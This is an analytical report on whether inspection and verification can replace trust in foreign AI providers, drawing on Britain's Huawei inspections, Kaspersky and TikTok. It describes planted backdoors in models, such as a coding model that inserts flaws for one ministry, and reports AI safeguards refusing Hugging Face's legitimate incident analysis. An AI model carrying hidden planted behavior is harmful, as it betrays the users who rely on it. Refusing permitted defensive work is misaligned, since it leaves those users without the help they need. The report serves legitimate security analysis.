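# Can technical assurance replace trust in a foreign AI model provider?

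## What does a user have to trust a foreign model provider not to do?

A foreign AI model provider trains a model in one country and supplies it to users in another, either as an online service or as downloadable files. This becomes a security question when the buyer's government distrusts the seller's, because the model may read confidential documents, write code for a bank or a ministry, and take actions inside the buyer's systems. American officials raise this question about Chinese models, and European officials raise it about American ones. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) cites a 2023 argument by Chinese military commentators that Western models carry Western political values in their training data and could subtly influence their users.

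Both kinds of dependence are already large, though the figures are patchy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell access to AI models through their clouds, together hold 70 percent of the European cloud market, according to the chair of a French parliamentary inquiry (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). The US government's AI testing center reported in September 2025 that downloads of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since that January (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). This figure doesn't show DeepSeek's market share or how much the downloaded models are used. The House Homeland Security Committee, which studied Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor for a joint report in November 2026, found that Chinese models were widely used across the American economy and that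 much of this use was hard to track.

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in February 2026, has 744 billion of them, according to Remler. The provider sets the weights through training, on machines it controls. It runs enormous amounts of text and exercises through the model and adjusts the weights slightly each time to bring the outputs closer to what it wants. Nobody can tell everything a model will do by reading its weights. In inference, a computer uses the finished weights to calculate an answer to a user's prompt, piece by piece. Unlike training, inference can happen anywhere that has the weights and enough computing power.

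### Three separate fears

Political debate tends to run three fears together. They need separating, since evidence that settles one may have no bearing on another.

Collection means that the provider, or an intelligence service with power over it, keeps and reads what users send. The prompts alone can be valuable, because people paste contracts, medical notes and source code into them. But collection is possible only if someone on the provider's side receives the data.

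Planted behavior is conduct that a provider deliberately trains into a model and hides from its users. For example, a coding model might write sound code for everyone, but insert a small security flaw when the file names suggest a particular defense ministry. Planted behavior that stays dormant until a particular input (the trigger) appears is called a backdoor. Open political slant doesn't count as planted behavior. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require models to "reflect socialist core values", as Remler notes, and because the rule is public, users can expect its effects even if they don't know how far those effects go in a given model. Careless security doesn't count either, because a model that any attacker can hijack is hazardous even if the provider never intended the weakness.

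The risk of withdrawal or alteration is that the provider, or its government, cuts off the service or changes it when the user most needs it. For example, a witness before the Assemblée nationale said that when the United States sanctions a person, American suppliers close all of that person's accounts, and any attempt to sign up with another American company fails. Supply from China is no more secure. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) described reports that Beijing was considering restricting exports of its companies' models, while officials in Washington were threatening the same companies with sanctions.

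Altering a service can be less obvious than cutting it off. In July 2026 the American AI company Hugging Face was trying to analyze a break-in to its own systems, but the safeguards on the leading American models blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator handling real attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, on its own hardware, which, as Uren points out, also kept sensitive data inside the company. The American providers' ordinary rules had made their models useless for an urgent job without any government order.

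Users who protect their data from a foreign government may still have to trust the supplier not to cut off access. Two French companies, Orange and Capgemini, set up a cloud called Bleu that runs Microsoft's technology on French-controlled machines. The aim was to keep data out of reach of American law. French senators rejected this as a lasting solution in *L’urgence d’agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, the Sénat's summary of a 2025 inquiry into public purchasing, because the American supplier could still interrupt access to the technology.

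### How the model reaches the user

How much each fear matters depends on who controls the machine that runs the model. In a hosted service, the model runs on the provider's machines, and the user reaches it through an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, the provider publishes the weights for download. A third party, typically a cloud company, can then host the model and sell access to it. Users can also self-host the model, which means running it on machines controlled by them or by a contractor they choose. A company can also adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product, and the product's users may not know whose model it is.

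| Form of delivery | Collection | Planted behavior | Withdrawal or alteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider's own app or interface | Provider receives every prompt | Possible, and outsiders can test only through the service | Provider can cut off or change the model at any time |
| Third party hosting open weights | Host receives the prompts; the provider need not | Travels with the weights | Host can stop, but another host can offer the same weights |
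| Self-hosting | Prompts stay on the user's machines unless other software, or the model's own access to a network, lets them out | Travels with the weights, which the user can examine | The copy keeps working; newer versions may never come |
| Model inside another product | Depends on how the product's maker runs the model | Travels with the weights, and the user may not know which model to test | Product's maker can swap the model, or lose access to it |

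The planted-behavior column barely changes from row to row because moving a model doesn't change what training put into its weights. Running the model on a more trusted party's machine changes who can see the prompts and who can switch the model off.

### Trust, assurance and verification

Trust means relying on a provider's good conduct without being able to check it. Technical assurance is evidence, from inspection, cryptography, hardware or testing, that a system does what someone claims it does. Assurance comes in degrees. Ten thousand test prompts without a suspicious answer provide some, and a hundred thousand provide somewhat more. Verification is narrower. It settles one stated claim through a check that the user, or an examiner the user chooses, can carry out without taking the provider's word for the result. For example, a user who downloads a model can compute a cryptographic fingerprint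 of the file and compare it with the published one. A match verifies that the two files are identical, but not that the published file is harmless. Much confusion in this field comes from treating verification of a narrow claim as proof of a broader one.

Claims also differ in whether they are about the present or the future. Someone could in principle check a claim about a present state, such as "This machine is now running this code," but "We will never pass your data to our government" is about intent and future conduct, which nobody can check yet.

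The three risks differ in how much an inspection can establish. A planted behavior is either in the weights now or not, though it is difficult to find. Whether data is being collected is a fact about the machines involved, but it can change after they are checked. Withdrawal of service is a future decision, so no inspection can show that a provider will keep serving a customer through a crisis, although a customer who holds a copy of the weights has less need to know.

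A user can sometimes rely on a claim about the present instead of one about the future. For example, a customer whose provider holds the key to its files depends on the provider's promise not to use it. That promise matters much less if only the customer holds the key, and the customer then needs to know whether anyone else has it. This is the most useful thing technical assurance offers here, because a provider may make a promise sincerely and still break it when its government orders it to.

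### What governments can compel

The argument that a government could legally compel a company to help it is older than AI models. The United States used it when it banned software from Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. For Chinese providers, the argument starts from Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law* (2017), which requires any organization or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work" in accordance with the law.

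*Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) describes the articles that make this duty enforceable. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help. Article 16 lets them question people and examine their files, and Article 17 lets them commandeer communications equipment and buildings. The law doesn't define "intelligence work" and grants no right to refuse. It sets penalties for people who "obstruct" that work but doesn't distinguish obstruction from failing to help. A company that thinks a demand is improper can complain, perhaps only to the agency that made it, and Tanner found no procedure for suspending the demand in the meantime. The wording doesn't limit "support" to handing over stored data, so it could plausibly include changing a product.

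Specialists disagree about whom the law covers. The May 2017 draft named enterprises explicitly, while the final text refers only to "organizations". Tanner reads the change as a softening that the drafters had to accept. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief from Sweden's national knowledge center on China, reads it as a deliberate widening to cover every kind of organization. On Carlsson's reading, the law binds a foreign company's operations in China but not its parent abroad, and it can reach the overseas subsidiaries of a Chinese parent. If so, a Chinese provider does not escape the law by serving foreign customers through a company registered elsewhere.

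Carlsson also doubts that the law's wording matters very much. Chinese citizens and firms already had to cooperate before 2017 because of custom and unequal power, and a legal system integrated with the party-state gives them little protection if they resist. This seems the stronger point, and it means that a narrower statute would reassure nobody. But it concerns only what an agency could demand, and neither Tanner nor Carlsson offers proof that one has demanded users' prompts from an AI company.

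Two American statutes raise the corresponding concern in Europe. The CLOUD Act of March 2018 lets American authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even when the data are stored in another country, as ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* explains. The act is used for criminal investigations. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told the Assemblée nationale in May 2026 that a demand for content requires a judge's approval and probable cause to believe that the data contain evidence of a specific serious crime.

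Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is an intelligence power and works differently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit procedures to a special court, which can approve them for up to a year. The government can then direct communications companies to help it collect the messages of non-Americans whom it reasonably believes to be abroad, without a court order for each target. Michigan Public (2026) reports that this affects hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year. The French senators' summary says both statutes require only a judge's authorization, which obscures the difference that should matter most to a European customer, namely that the judge under Section 702 approves the procedures and never sees individual cases.

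Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026, but orders already issued stay in force until they expire. The surveillance court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, so the program can continue until March 2027 (Brennan Center, *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*). The Congressional Research Service points out that the court can still hold companies in contempt if they refuse to comply, as some commentators have suggested they might. It also notes that in 2008 the court upheld directives issued under an earlier surveillance law that had expired. After the last order expires, the government would generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. That may never happen, because Congress could revive the program first. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*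 (Baratta, 2026) reported in November on a plan to do so through the annual defense bill. Congress has also been arguing over which companies count as communications providers, and the answer would affect whether a firm that only serves an AI model has to help with surveillance.

The best-known European evidence on these laws is the testimony of Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to a French Senate inquiry on June 10, 2025. Asked to guarantee that French citizens' data held by Microsoft would never go to foreign authorities without the French authorities' agreement, he answered, "Non, je ne peux pas le garantir" ("No, I cannot guarantee it"). The Senate built much of its case for European suppliers on this reply. It is narrower evidence than its fame suggests, because Carniaux conceded that the law could force a disclosure but did not say that one had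 taken place.

At a second sworn hearing, before the Assemblée nationale on May 13, 2026, De Bilbao said that Microsoft had never handed over data from a European public administration and had handed over data from one private company in three years. Amazon's representative said the company had given the American government no data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Google's representative said that American law allows the company to report FISA demands only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. The chair, Philippe Latombe, questioned how the others could give exact counts of secret requests, and why Congress would debate FISA if it yielded so little. When the rapporteur asked whether the companies would obey a final American court order, only Google's representative gave a plain yes.

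The American companies can challenge such orders. Microsoft says it has won a case in federal court over a FISA order, and Tanner found no comparable recourse for firms in China. That difference probably affects how often each government compels companies and how likely the public is to hear of it. Even so, no company subject to either country's laws can give the guarantee the French senators asked for.

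Under questioning, the companies repeatedly turned from legal arguments to technical ones. De Bilbao said that Microsoft cannot supply data when the customer holds the encryption keys and the data is processed under confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data from the machine's operator during processing. Amazon's Arnaud David made a similar case for Nitro, the company's own server hardware, saying that a firm can hand over only what it can technically reach. These arguments cover only collection, but unlike a promise to go to court, they are claims about how a machine works today, which someone outside the company can examine, at least in principle.

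## What did Britain learn from inspecting Huawei's equipment for ten years?

Britain spent a decade checking claims by Huawei, a distrusted Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, about how its machines worked, and published the results every year from 2015. Huawei became prominent in Britain after winning work on BT's network upgrade in 2004, and it later sold to most of the other large operators. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where British specialists searched its products for security flaws.

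### Who ran the laboratory

Huawei owned the center and paid all its costs, but GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had a large say in who worked there. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015), staff had to be British nationals and pass the same vetting as intelligence officers. Andy Hopkins, who ran the center until 2015, had spent 40 years at GCHQ. A GCHQ official chaired the panel that chose his successor, and Huawei approved the choice. The staff could examine Huawei's products and source code and question its engineers. A government review in 2013 concluded that a laboratory inside the company was the best way to keep that access.

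Huawei paid the inspectors, so their independence was an obvious concern. After a parliamentary committee asked for closer supervision, the government set up the Oversight Board in early 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei director was the deputy chair, and civil servants and telecoms executives filled most of the other seats. Each year the government paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the center's budget, hiring, choice of work or findings.

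The auditors mostly found minor problems. Huawei's British managers had been setting the staff's bonuses without review by the center's own managers. In 2019 Huawei received three reports, all on low-impact issues, before the government and the operators did. The audits didn't cover the quality of the technical work, which GCHQ reviewed separately. The best evidence that the center was independent is probably its findings, which were so damaging to Huawei that it's hard to imagine the company approving them.

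HCSEC was small, with 39 staff at the end of 2020, according to its Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). They produced 30 reports that year, although the pandemic kept them out of the building for part of it. Of the reports, 24 were product evaluations, which examine one product in isolation. Five were solution evaluations, which test several products together as an operator would use them, and one was a study of software quality.

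The government wanted every relevant product evaluated at least every two years, but the products kept changing. In 2019 the center had to analyze five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). Huawei said all five came from one global product line, but its patches were so large that the inspectors had to treat each version as separate software.

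### Was the inspected code the code in the network?

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, a file of machine instructions, and the binary is what runs in the network. Source code is much easier to inspect, but a company could hand over clean source code and ship a binary made from something else, either deliberately or through muddle. Binary equivalence is proof that the software running in a product comes from the source code that the inspectors examined. The British procedure, which the board set out in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), amounts to four steps:

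1. Huawei delivers the complete source code for a product, together with the build environment, meaning the compilers, scripts and settings that its engineers use.
2. The center's staff compile the code themselves in Banbury.
3. They compare their binary with the one Huawei released to customers and explain any differences. The two files don't have to be identical.
4. They confirm that the operators' equipment runs the released binary.

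Without this proof, inspectors can learn almost nothing about the network from a clean review of the source code. The proof shows only that they reviewed the right code, which may still be bad. A flaw inserted by the compiler could also go unnoticed, because it would appear in both binaries.

The center first tried this in 2011 and failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for the features British operators had bought. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) still described the early work on equivalence as promising. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and redelivered it during 2017. The board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) noted that every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

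The inspectors had the full code, but Huawei's own engineers couldn't reliably build the same binary from it twice. Their build machines held leftovers from earlier jobs, and some of their outdated compilers could produce different output from the same input. After a lot of work, the two sides could rebuild one broadband product consistently, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software that their networks didn't have.

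In 2018 the board expected to finish the program by mid-2020. A year later it doubted that the work was worth continuing until Huawei had rebuilt its whole process. The center then verified eight product builds in 2019. The board also reported eight for 2020 but did not make clear whether these were new. Nine years after the first attempt, the inspectors could match source code to product for only a handful of builds. Officials saw even this as a special project for Britain and doubted that Huawei would sustain it, although the company had promised equivalence for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

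The center's inspectors tested finished software as well as source code, so The Strategist's *Huawei*, an Australian commentary, goes too far in concluding that much of their testing might be irrelevant to the equipment actually in use. In one study of the binary from a 4G base station, they found that 22 percent of the calls to one family of text-copying functions were to unsafe versions. A flaw found this way is real whatever the source code looks like. Favorable results were much less reliable, because for most products in most years the inspectors couldn't link the source code they had reviewed to the software running on the network. If they found nothing wrong in the code, they couldn't conclude that the network was also free of flaws. Users of AI models have a similar problem when they can't tell whether the model answering them is the one an auditor tested.

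### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

In each of its first three reports, the last of which was *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the center had met its obligations to provide assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". In July 2018 the board said it could offer "only limited assurance" that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated, and it repeated that phrase in 2019 and 2020.

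The board gave two main reasons for changing its verdict in 2018. Nobody could trace the inspected code to the installed software, and Huawei was relying on another company's operating system that would leave mainstream support in 2020, years before some of the equipment was due to retire. Nothing suggests that the equipment itself got worse that year. The board had already reported the incomplete source code and the unrepeatable builds in 2017, when its verdict was still favorable. The early verdicts therefore look too generous, and anyone who read only the headline conclusion would have had little warning.

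"Limited assurance" had a fairly precise meaning. Officials at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that dealt with Huawei, thought they could manage the risk from equipment already in Britain because they knew its defects from years of inspection. In an emergency, they could tell Huawei what to fix. They wrote in March 2019 that new products would very probably be harder to manage, and that products the center hadn't examined would very probably have problems of their own.

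The defects were often basic. One version of the 4G base station's software contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions, along with 304 partial copies. Fixing a flaw in one copy would not fix it in the others. A later version had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. Elsewhere, programmers had redefined a function with a safe-sounding name so that it ran the unsafe version. The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

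Huawei had been slow to accept such criticism, and in 2016 it rejected a report by the center on many of the same problems. It later promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, but in 2019 the inspectors found critical vulnerabilities in its broadband equipment, and Huawei's repair added a command that switched off other protections. The center normally reported flaws to Huawei, the NCSC and affected operators at the same time, but that year it delayed giving Huawei the full details of at least one flaw of national significance so that the British side could protect itself first.

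All this looked like incompetence, and the NCSC said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. But that opinion covered only the defects it knew of, and the inspectors could not rule out others because they could not match most of the source code to the finished products. Huawei (2019) was therefore wrong to announce that the board's report confirmed there were no backdoors in its technology.

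American officials could use the same findings. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a law firm's summary, observed that the findings supported Washington's concerns with technical detail, even though the British saw no state interference. This use is easier to defend than Huawei's, because an intelligence service doesn't need to plant a flaw if it can exploit one that careless programmers left behind. A planted flaw could also easily pass for an honest mistake among the several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues the center reported in 2018.

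### Why Britain decided to remove Huawei

The poor verdicts didn't lead directly to a ban. On January 28, 2020, after two reports of limited assurance, the government let operators keep using Huawei equipment within limits and made the center's continued work one of the safeguards.

The United States then tightened its restrictions on Huawei, which it had put on a trade blacklist, the Entity List, in May 2019. On May 15, 2020, the Commerce Department extended its controls to certain goods made abroad, as Covington's *Commerce Department Amends Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule, Further Restricting Transfers to Huawei* (2020) explains. According to 5Gradar's *Special Huawei report*, companies anywhere in the world could no longer be part of Huawei's supply chain if they used American technology in their design tools or manufacturing.

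For the inspectors, this meant that Huawei would be selling different equipment. In late 2019, they had already seen Huawei replacing American components because of the first sanctions. The center found that it would have to analyze hardware more thoroughly to be as confident in the redesigned products, which might reduce the number it could examine and therefore the number Britain could use.

On July 14, 2020, the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because it feared that the American rule would make it harder for both the NCSC and the center to provide sufficient assurance for some of those products. It also said that the sanctions had increased the risk to British networks.

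The technical argument may not have been the real reason for Britain's decision, which 5Gradar's headline said the United States had "forced". Not every operator faced an immediate shortage. Telecoms.com reported, in *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense*, that officials expected supplies to suffer within three to twelve months, but also that Huawei had offered to reserve five years' worth of equipment for two British operators. However, the NCSC had warned about unfamiliar products 16 months earlier, before the American rule existed, which makes the official explanation credible but doesn't show that it was the only reason. The Oversight Board had no input into the decision, although its chairman also ran the NCSC.

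### What inspection depended on

The inspections needed Huawei's cooperation at every stage, and the HCSEC Oversight Board recorded several ways it could falter. In 2020 Huawei delivered six of nine hardware requests late. The letter that gave the center's director authority over money and staff expired that December, and Huawei was slow to replace it. A contractual matter related to uncertainty over a new telecoms security law limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the center examined. The board found that the late deliveries and the expired letter did no harm that year. In a serious dispute, however, Huawei could have used any of these three problems to obstruct the work.

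Inspection required more than Huawei's cooperation. The United States considered Huawei dangerous, but its blacklist made it harder for Britain, an ally, to inspect the company's equipment. The blacklist also covered the center, which was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, so the inspectors had trouble obtaining some of their testing tools. On November 1, 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved the center into a separate company that was outside the blacklist but still indirectly owned by Huawei.

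The inspectors' knowledge was also specific to particular versions of particular products. It lost much of its value when Huawei had to change its chips, and would have done so even if the company had been completely honest. AI providers often choose to replace their models, so model inspectors would routinely face the same loss.

NCSC officials maintained that the arrangement had succeeded, and they saw the discovery of so many defects as a sign of "the model working properly". Huawei's repairs also supported their view. The company fixed every vulnerability that the center reported in 2020, and by the start of 2021 only a quarter of the circuit boards with the outdated operating system still needed attention. The NCSC also knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities found in 2019 against a British network. In a statement in Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the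 unclear*, Huawei called itself the only vendor under such a center. If so, the results can't show that its equipment was worse than its competitors', because nobody had examined theirs as closely.

The case against the center is that its inspections addressed the wrong risk. The strategic fear, which also motivated the American program to remove Huawei equipment, was that Beijing might one day order the company to spy on a network or disable it. Inspecting source code could not show how Huawei's managers would respond to such an order, and the company could change the software later through an update.

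Inspection gave British operators detailed knowledge of weaknesses in their networks and got many of them fixed, a substantial achievement for about 40 people. Ministers don't seem to have expected it to also settle the strategic question of how far to rely on Huawei. In January 2020, the NCSC advised limiting the use of equipment from every "high risk vendor", however well that equipment did under inspection.

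## Why did the United States reject the assurances offered by Kaspersky and TikTok?

In two later cases, American officials started by asking whether a hostile government might order a company to misuse its own product, a question that Britain's inspections of Huawei could not settle. Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, and TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, both offered to open their source code to outsiders and change how they handled users' data. Officials told ByteDance in March 2023 that its plan wasn't enough, and in April 2024 Congress passed a law to bar TikTok from the American market unless ByteDance sold its US operation. The Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's software two months later.

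### Kaspersky's offer

Antivirus software has to be intrusive. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can read everything on the machine. Its maker regularly sends it new signatures, the patterns it uses to recognize malware. Customers who join the Kaspersky Security Network also send the company information, which can include their location, downloaded files and running programs.

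Kaspersky launched its Global Transparency Initiative in 2017 to address concerns about trusting its software. The company let governments and business customers review its source code at dedicated centers, the first in Zurich, and processed threat-related data from North American users on Swiss servers. After the Commerce Department sent Kaspersky its preliminary findings in October 2023, the company proposed further safeguards. Commerce found them insufficient in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination*, which the secretary of commerce signed on June 14, 2024.

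The Commerce Department's case against Kaspersky started with Russia's jurisdiction over the company. Kaspersky does much of its software development in Russia, a Russian company holds the rights to the product, and the founder and majority owner, Eugene Kaspersky, lives in Russia. Russian law obliges such a company to help the FSB, the country's security service. According to a legal expert's report that Commerce cited, this help could include installing equipment supplied by the FSB. The company did not dispute that Russia has jurisdiction over it or that it must comply with the FSB's requests.

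The Commerce Department then considered Kaspersky's safeguards against orders from the Russian government, collection of users' data, and sabotage. It kept the appendix containing its detailed reasoning confidential to protect business information, so the public can see its main objections but not the full proposals.

| What Kaspersky offered or already had | Danger | Commerce's objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
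| Changes to its US operations and staffing | Orders from Moscow | Employees abroad, including in Russia, would keep their technical access |
| Rules limiting staff in Russia to aggregated or unattributable data | Collection | Company leaders could change the rules at will, engineers could get around them by building flaws into the software, and the data could still identify people |
| Further limits on data (details confidential) | Collection | Flaws could still enter while engineers designed the software, mostly outside the United States |
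| Safeguards to keep malicious code off customers' machines | Sabotage | Kaspersky wouldn't need to send malware, because it could tell attackers about the machines it protects |
| Further safeguards against sabotage (details confidential) | Sabotage | Kaspersky could still withhold new signatures or misuse its access to the kernel |

Even a flawless code review would not resolve most of these objections. Every day, Kaspersky can change the indicators that its network searches for, so a reviewer who approves the software knows little about what it will look for the next day. The Swiss servers had the same weakness, since the company could modify the software on a customer's machine to send data to Russia instead. If Kaspersky withheld protection from a particular ministry by delaying the signature that would have stopped an attack, an inspector would find nothing wrong in the code.

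Starting September 29, 2024, the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from sending signature updates to American customers. Customers had about three months to find another product.

Kaspersky replied that Commerce lacked a sufficient factual basis for a ban. It said its staff in Russia could not link data to individuals and that it had several layers of protection against malicious code. Kaspersky had a point, at least on the public record. Commerce described what the software could do and what Russia had done elsewhere, but gave no example of Kaspersky spying on a customer or sabotaging one. Commerce also complained that none of the data safeguards was "completely effective", a standard that hardly any security measure meets. But Commerce's case was about what Kaspersky could do, so a clean record could not have rebutted it.

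Commerce exempted Kaspersky's threat intelligence, training and consulting from the ban when they were purely informational or educational, presumably because these services give the company no access to customers' computers. It banned other companies from building Kaspersky's code into their own products, where users might not know it was there. So the ban depended more on whether a product gave Kaspersky access to computers than on the company's nationality.

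### Project Texas

TikTok's offer was more elaborate, and far more of it is public. Serious negotiations began in 2021, after the first Trump administration ordered ByteDance to sell and ByteDance sued. Over about a year and a half, the company and the government exchanged some 20 drafts of a national security agreement. TikTok also voluntarily began to carry out parts of the plan with the American cloud company Oracle, under the name Project Texas. The two companies spent several years and billions of dollars on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle’s Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025).

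The last draft, from August 2022, had three main parts, which the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024) summarizes. A new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would control Americans' data and operate apart from ByteDance, and its key managers would need government approval. Personal data would stay with the subsidiary except under limited access rules, but ByteDance could still receive public posts and "excepted data", which included certain technical fields and anything users had agreed to share. Oracle would store the data and inspect the source code, including that of the recommendation engine that chooses each user's videos. If TikTok broke certain terms, the government could order a temporary shutdown.

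Huawei's inspectors had struggled for nine years to match the code they read to the software in use. TikTok's plan addressed this problem without relying on ByteDance's word that the two matched. According to TikTok's description, Oracle would compile the app and deliver it to the app stores, and Oracle's cloud would not run code that had skipped the review.

### Why officials turned it down

On March 6, 2023, officials told ByteDance that the only workable solution was to sell the American operation to a trusted buyer and move the source code and the development of the algorithm out of China. TikTok gave much the same account of its talks that month (Fortune, 2024).

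One reason was the size of the software. In a sworn declaration for the U.S. government (2024), Justice Department official David Newman called a line-by-line review "a monumental undertaking" and said that even Oracle could not do it perfectly. The Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026) later estimated that TikTok's algorithms contained two billion lines of code. The draft agreement gave Oracle 180 days for its first review, so by that estimate it would have had to review about 11 million lines a day.

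William Farrell, the security officer of TikTok's data subsidiary, said that Oracle could start with the riskiest parts, such as the app on users' phones, and run automated tools over the rest rather than have people read everything. After the first review, Oracle could concentrate on changes. TikTok also hired three outside security firms to test the product. This is a sensible way to look for ordinary flaws, but it's less reassuring against an adversary who can guess which parts the reviewers will leave until last.

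Officials concluded that even if Oracle could verify every line of code, the Chinese government could exert influence through TikTok's commercial features. For example, TikTok's staff promote some videos and hold back others for business reasons. A reviewer can confirm that the promotion tool works as described, but the code doesn't show whether an employee used it to please an advertiser or Beijing. Under the plan, the data subsidiary had to approve such decisions in the United States, so this protection depended on the independence of its staff. The engine also ranks videos with machine-learning models, whose behavior comes partly from training and can't be determined from the source code alone. This is true of language models to a far greater degree.

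Newman compared TikTok with a Chinese investment in a business near a military base. In the case of the business, the government can demand fences, a guard, an entry log and cameras, and a stranger inside the fence is clearly a violation. He said TikTok's permitted and forbidden activities were "externally indistinguishable". Large amounts of data would flow to China under the agreement, and a monitor would have to tell the harmful flows from the legitimate ones.

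That difficulty came partly from the terms of the agreement, which allowed exceptions and so were much harder to police than a rule that no American data may leave. Newman said the company would never agree to stop sending data to Beijing to train the algorithm, while Farrell said the subsidiary's staff did the training on American data inside Oracle's cloud. The courts never settled which of them was right.

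Officials also doubted the value of the shutdown power. It covered failures such as refusing to let Oracle inspect the code or releasing code that Oracle hadn't reviewed, but not suspicions about the algorithm or evidence that Beijing could reach Americans' data. ByteDance could also have contested each step in court. Farrell complained that the government had never raised this objection, or its objections about excepted data and anonymization, during the negotiations. He said TikTok would have been willing to discuss changes, but officials did not grant the meetings it requested in December 2022 and February 2023.

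ByteDance's own conduct damaged its case. In December 2022 it admitted that employees had obtained the data of journalists who covered the company, including their IP addresses, to find out who was leaking information to them. The D.C. Circuit's opinion cites a congressional summary of press reports that ByteDance employees had monitored the locations of "specific U.S. citizens", though it doesn't mention that they had accessed journalists' data. People with knowledge of TikTok's operations also told law enforcement that employees had sent restricted data about American users through Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging system, which ran on servers in China. A review of the app's source code would not have revealed that employees were using data to track people or sending it through Lark.

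### Does monitoring require trust in the company?

According to the D.C. Circuit, the government lacked "the requisite trust" that ByteDance and its data subsidiary would comply in good faith. People often generalize this to mean that any verification scheme that needs the vendor's help also requires trust in the vendor. Steven Weber, an expert witness for TikTok, thought this reasoning was backward. In a declaration responding to the U.S. government, he argued that monitoring exists because trust is missing, and that the government had accepted outside monitors even for companies guilty of national security crimes, including the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE in 2017.

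Weber is right in general that monitoring has no use if a company must be trustworthy before anyone will agree to monitor it. But some parts of Project Texas require much more trust than others.

Some of Oracle's checks depended very little on ByteDance's good faith. Oracle could compile the app, keep the data on its own servers and block connections to unapproved addresses. Remote attestation, in which hardware reports what software a machine has loaded, can extend this kind of check to computers that the inspector doesn't own.

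Judging the code's purpose would have been harder. Oracle's reviewers would often have needed ByteDance's engineers to explain why a complicated function existed, and a dishonest engineer could give a plausible answer. Oracle could have reduced this dependence with more time and staff, but probably not eliminated it.

Inspection would not have helped with harm that ByteDance could do while following the rules, such as promoting permitted videos for a hidden reason or misusing excepted data. The government had to trust people to prevent such harm, particularly the staff of the data subsidiary. Officials predicted that these employees would not resist pressure from Beijing even if they knew about it. Because this was a prediction about how people would behave, neither Oracle nor TikTok could have disproved it with technical evidence.

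Officials cared so much about this remainder because ByteDance is under Chinese jurisdiction. As with Kaspersky, they did not need to show that the company wanted to do harm. Chinese law requires ByteDance to help with intelligence work, and a Communist Party committee inside the company included at least 138 employees at its Beijing office in 2022. TikTok answered that China had easier ways to collect Americans' data, such as hacking or buying it. That may well be true, but China could use those methods and TikTok as well.

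Jurisdiction alone, though, would justify excluding nearly every foreign company. Weber noted that American technology firms with engineers in China face the same theoretical risk and that the government doesn't require reviews of their code. European governments could also use the jurisdiction argument against American firms. The argument is much more persuasive when the company also keeps a power over the customer that nobody else can supervise, such as Kaspersky's ability to send daily updates or ByteDance's control of the algorithm's development. It therefore matters which powers an AI provider keeps after the sale.

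### What the courts decided

TikTok and ByteDance challenged the 2024 law as a violation of free speech and lost twice. The judges did not decide that inspection was unworkable, though supporters of the law sometimes cite the rulings as proof that it was.

The D.C. Circuit assumed that the law had to pass the strictest constitutional test. Under that test, the agreement TikTok offered would have defeated the law only if it protected national security as well as the law did, or almost as well. The judges said they had no doubt that the agreement would reduce the risk to some extent. But they treated the disputes over Oracle's review, the anonymization of data, the subsidiary's independence and the shutdown power as matters of judgment, on which they would not overrule the government. Even if they had resolved every factual dispute in TikTok's favor, they wrote, "the result would be the same."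 They also denied a request to appoint a special master, who could have recommended findings of fact, so no neutral expert tested whether Oracle could do the job.

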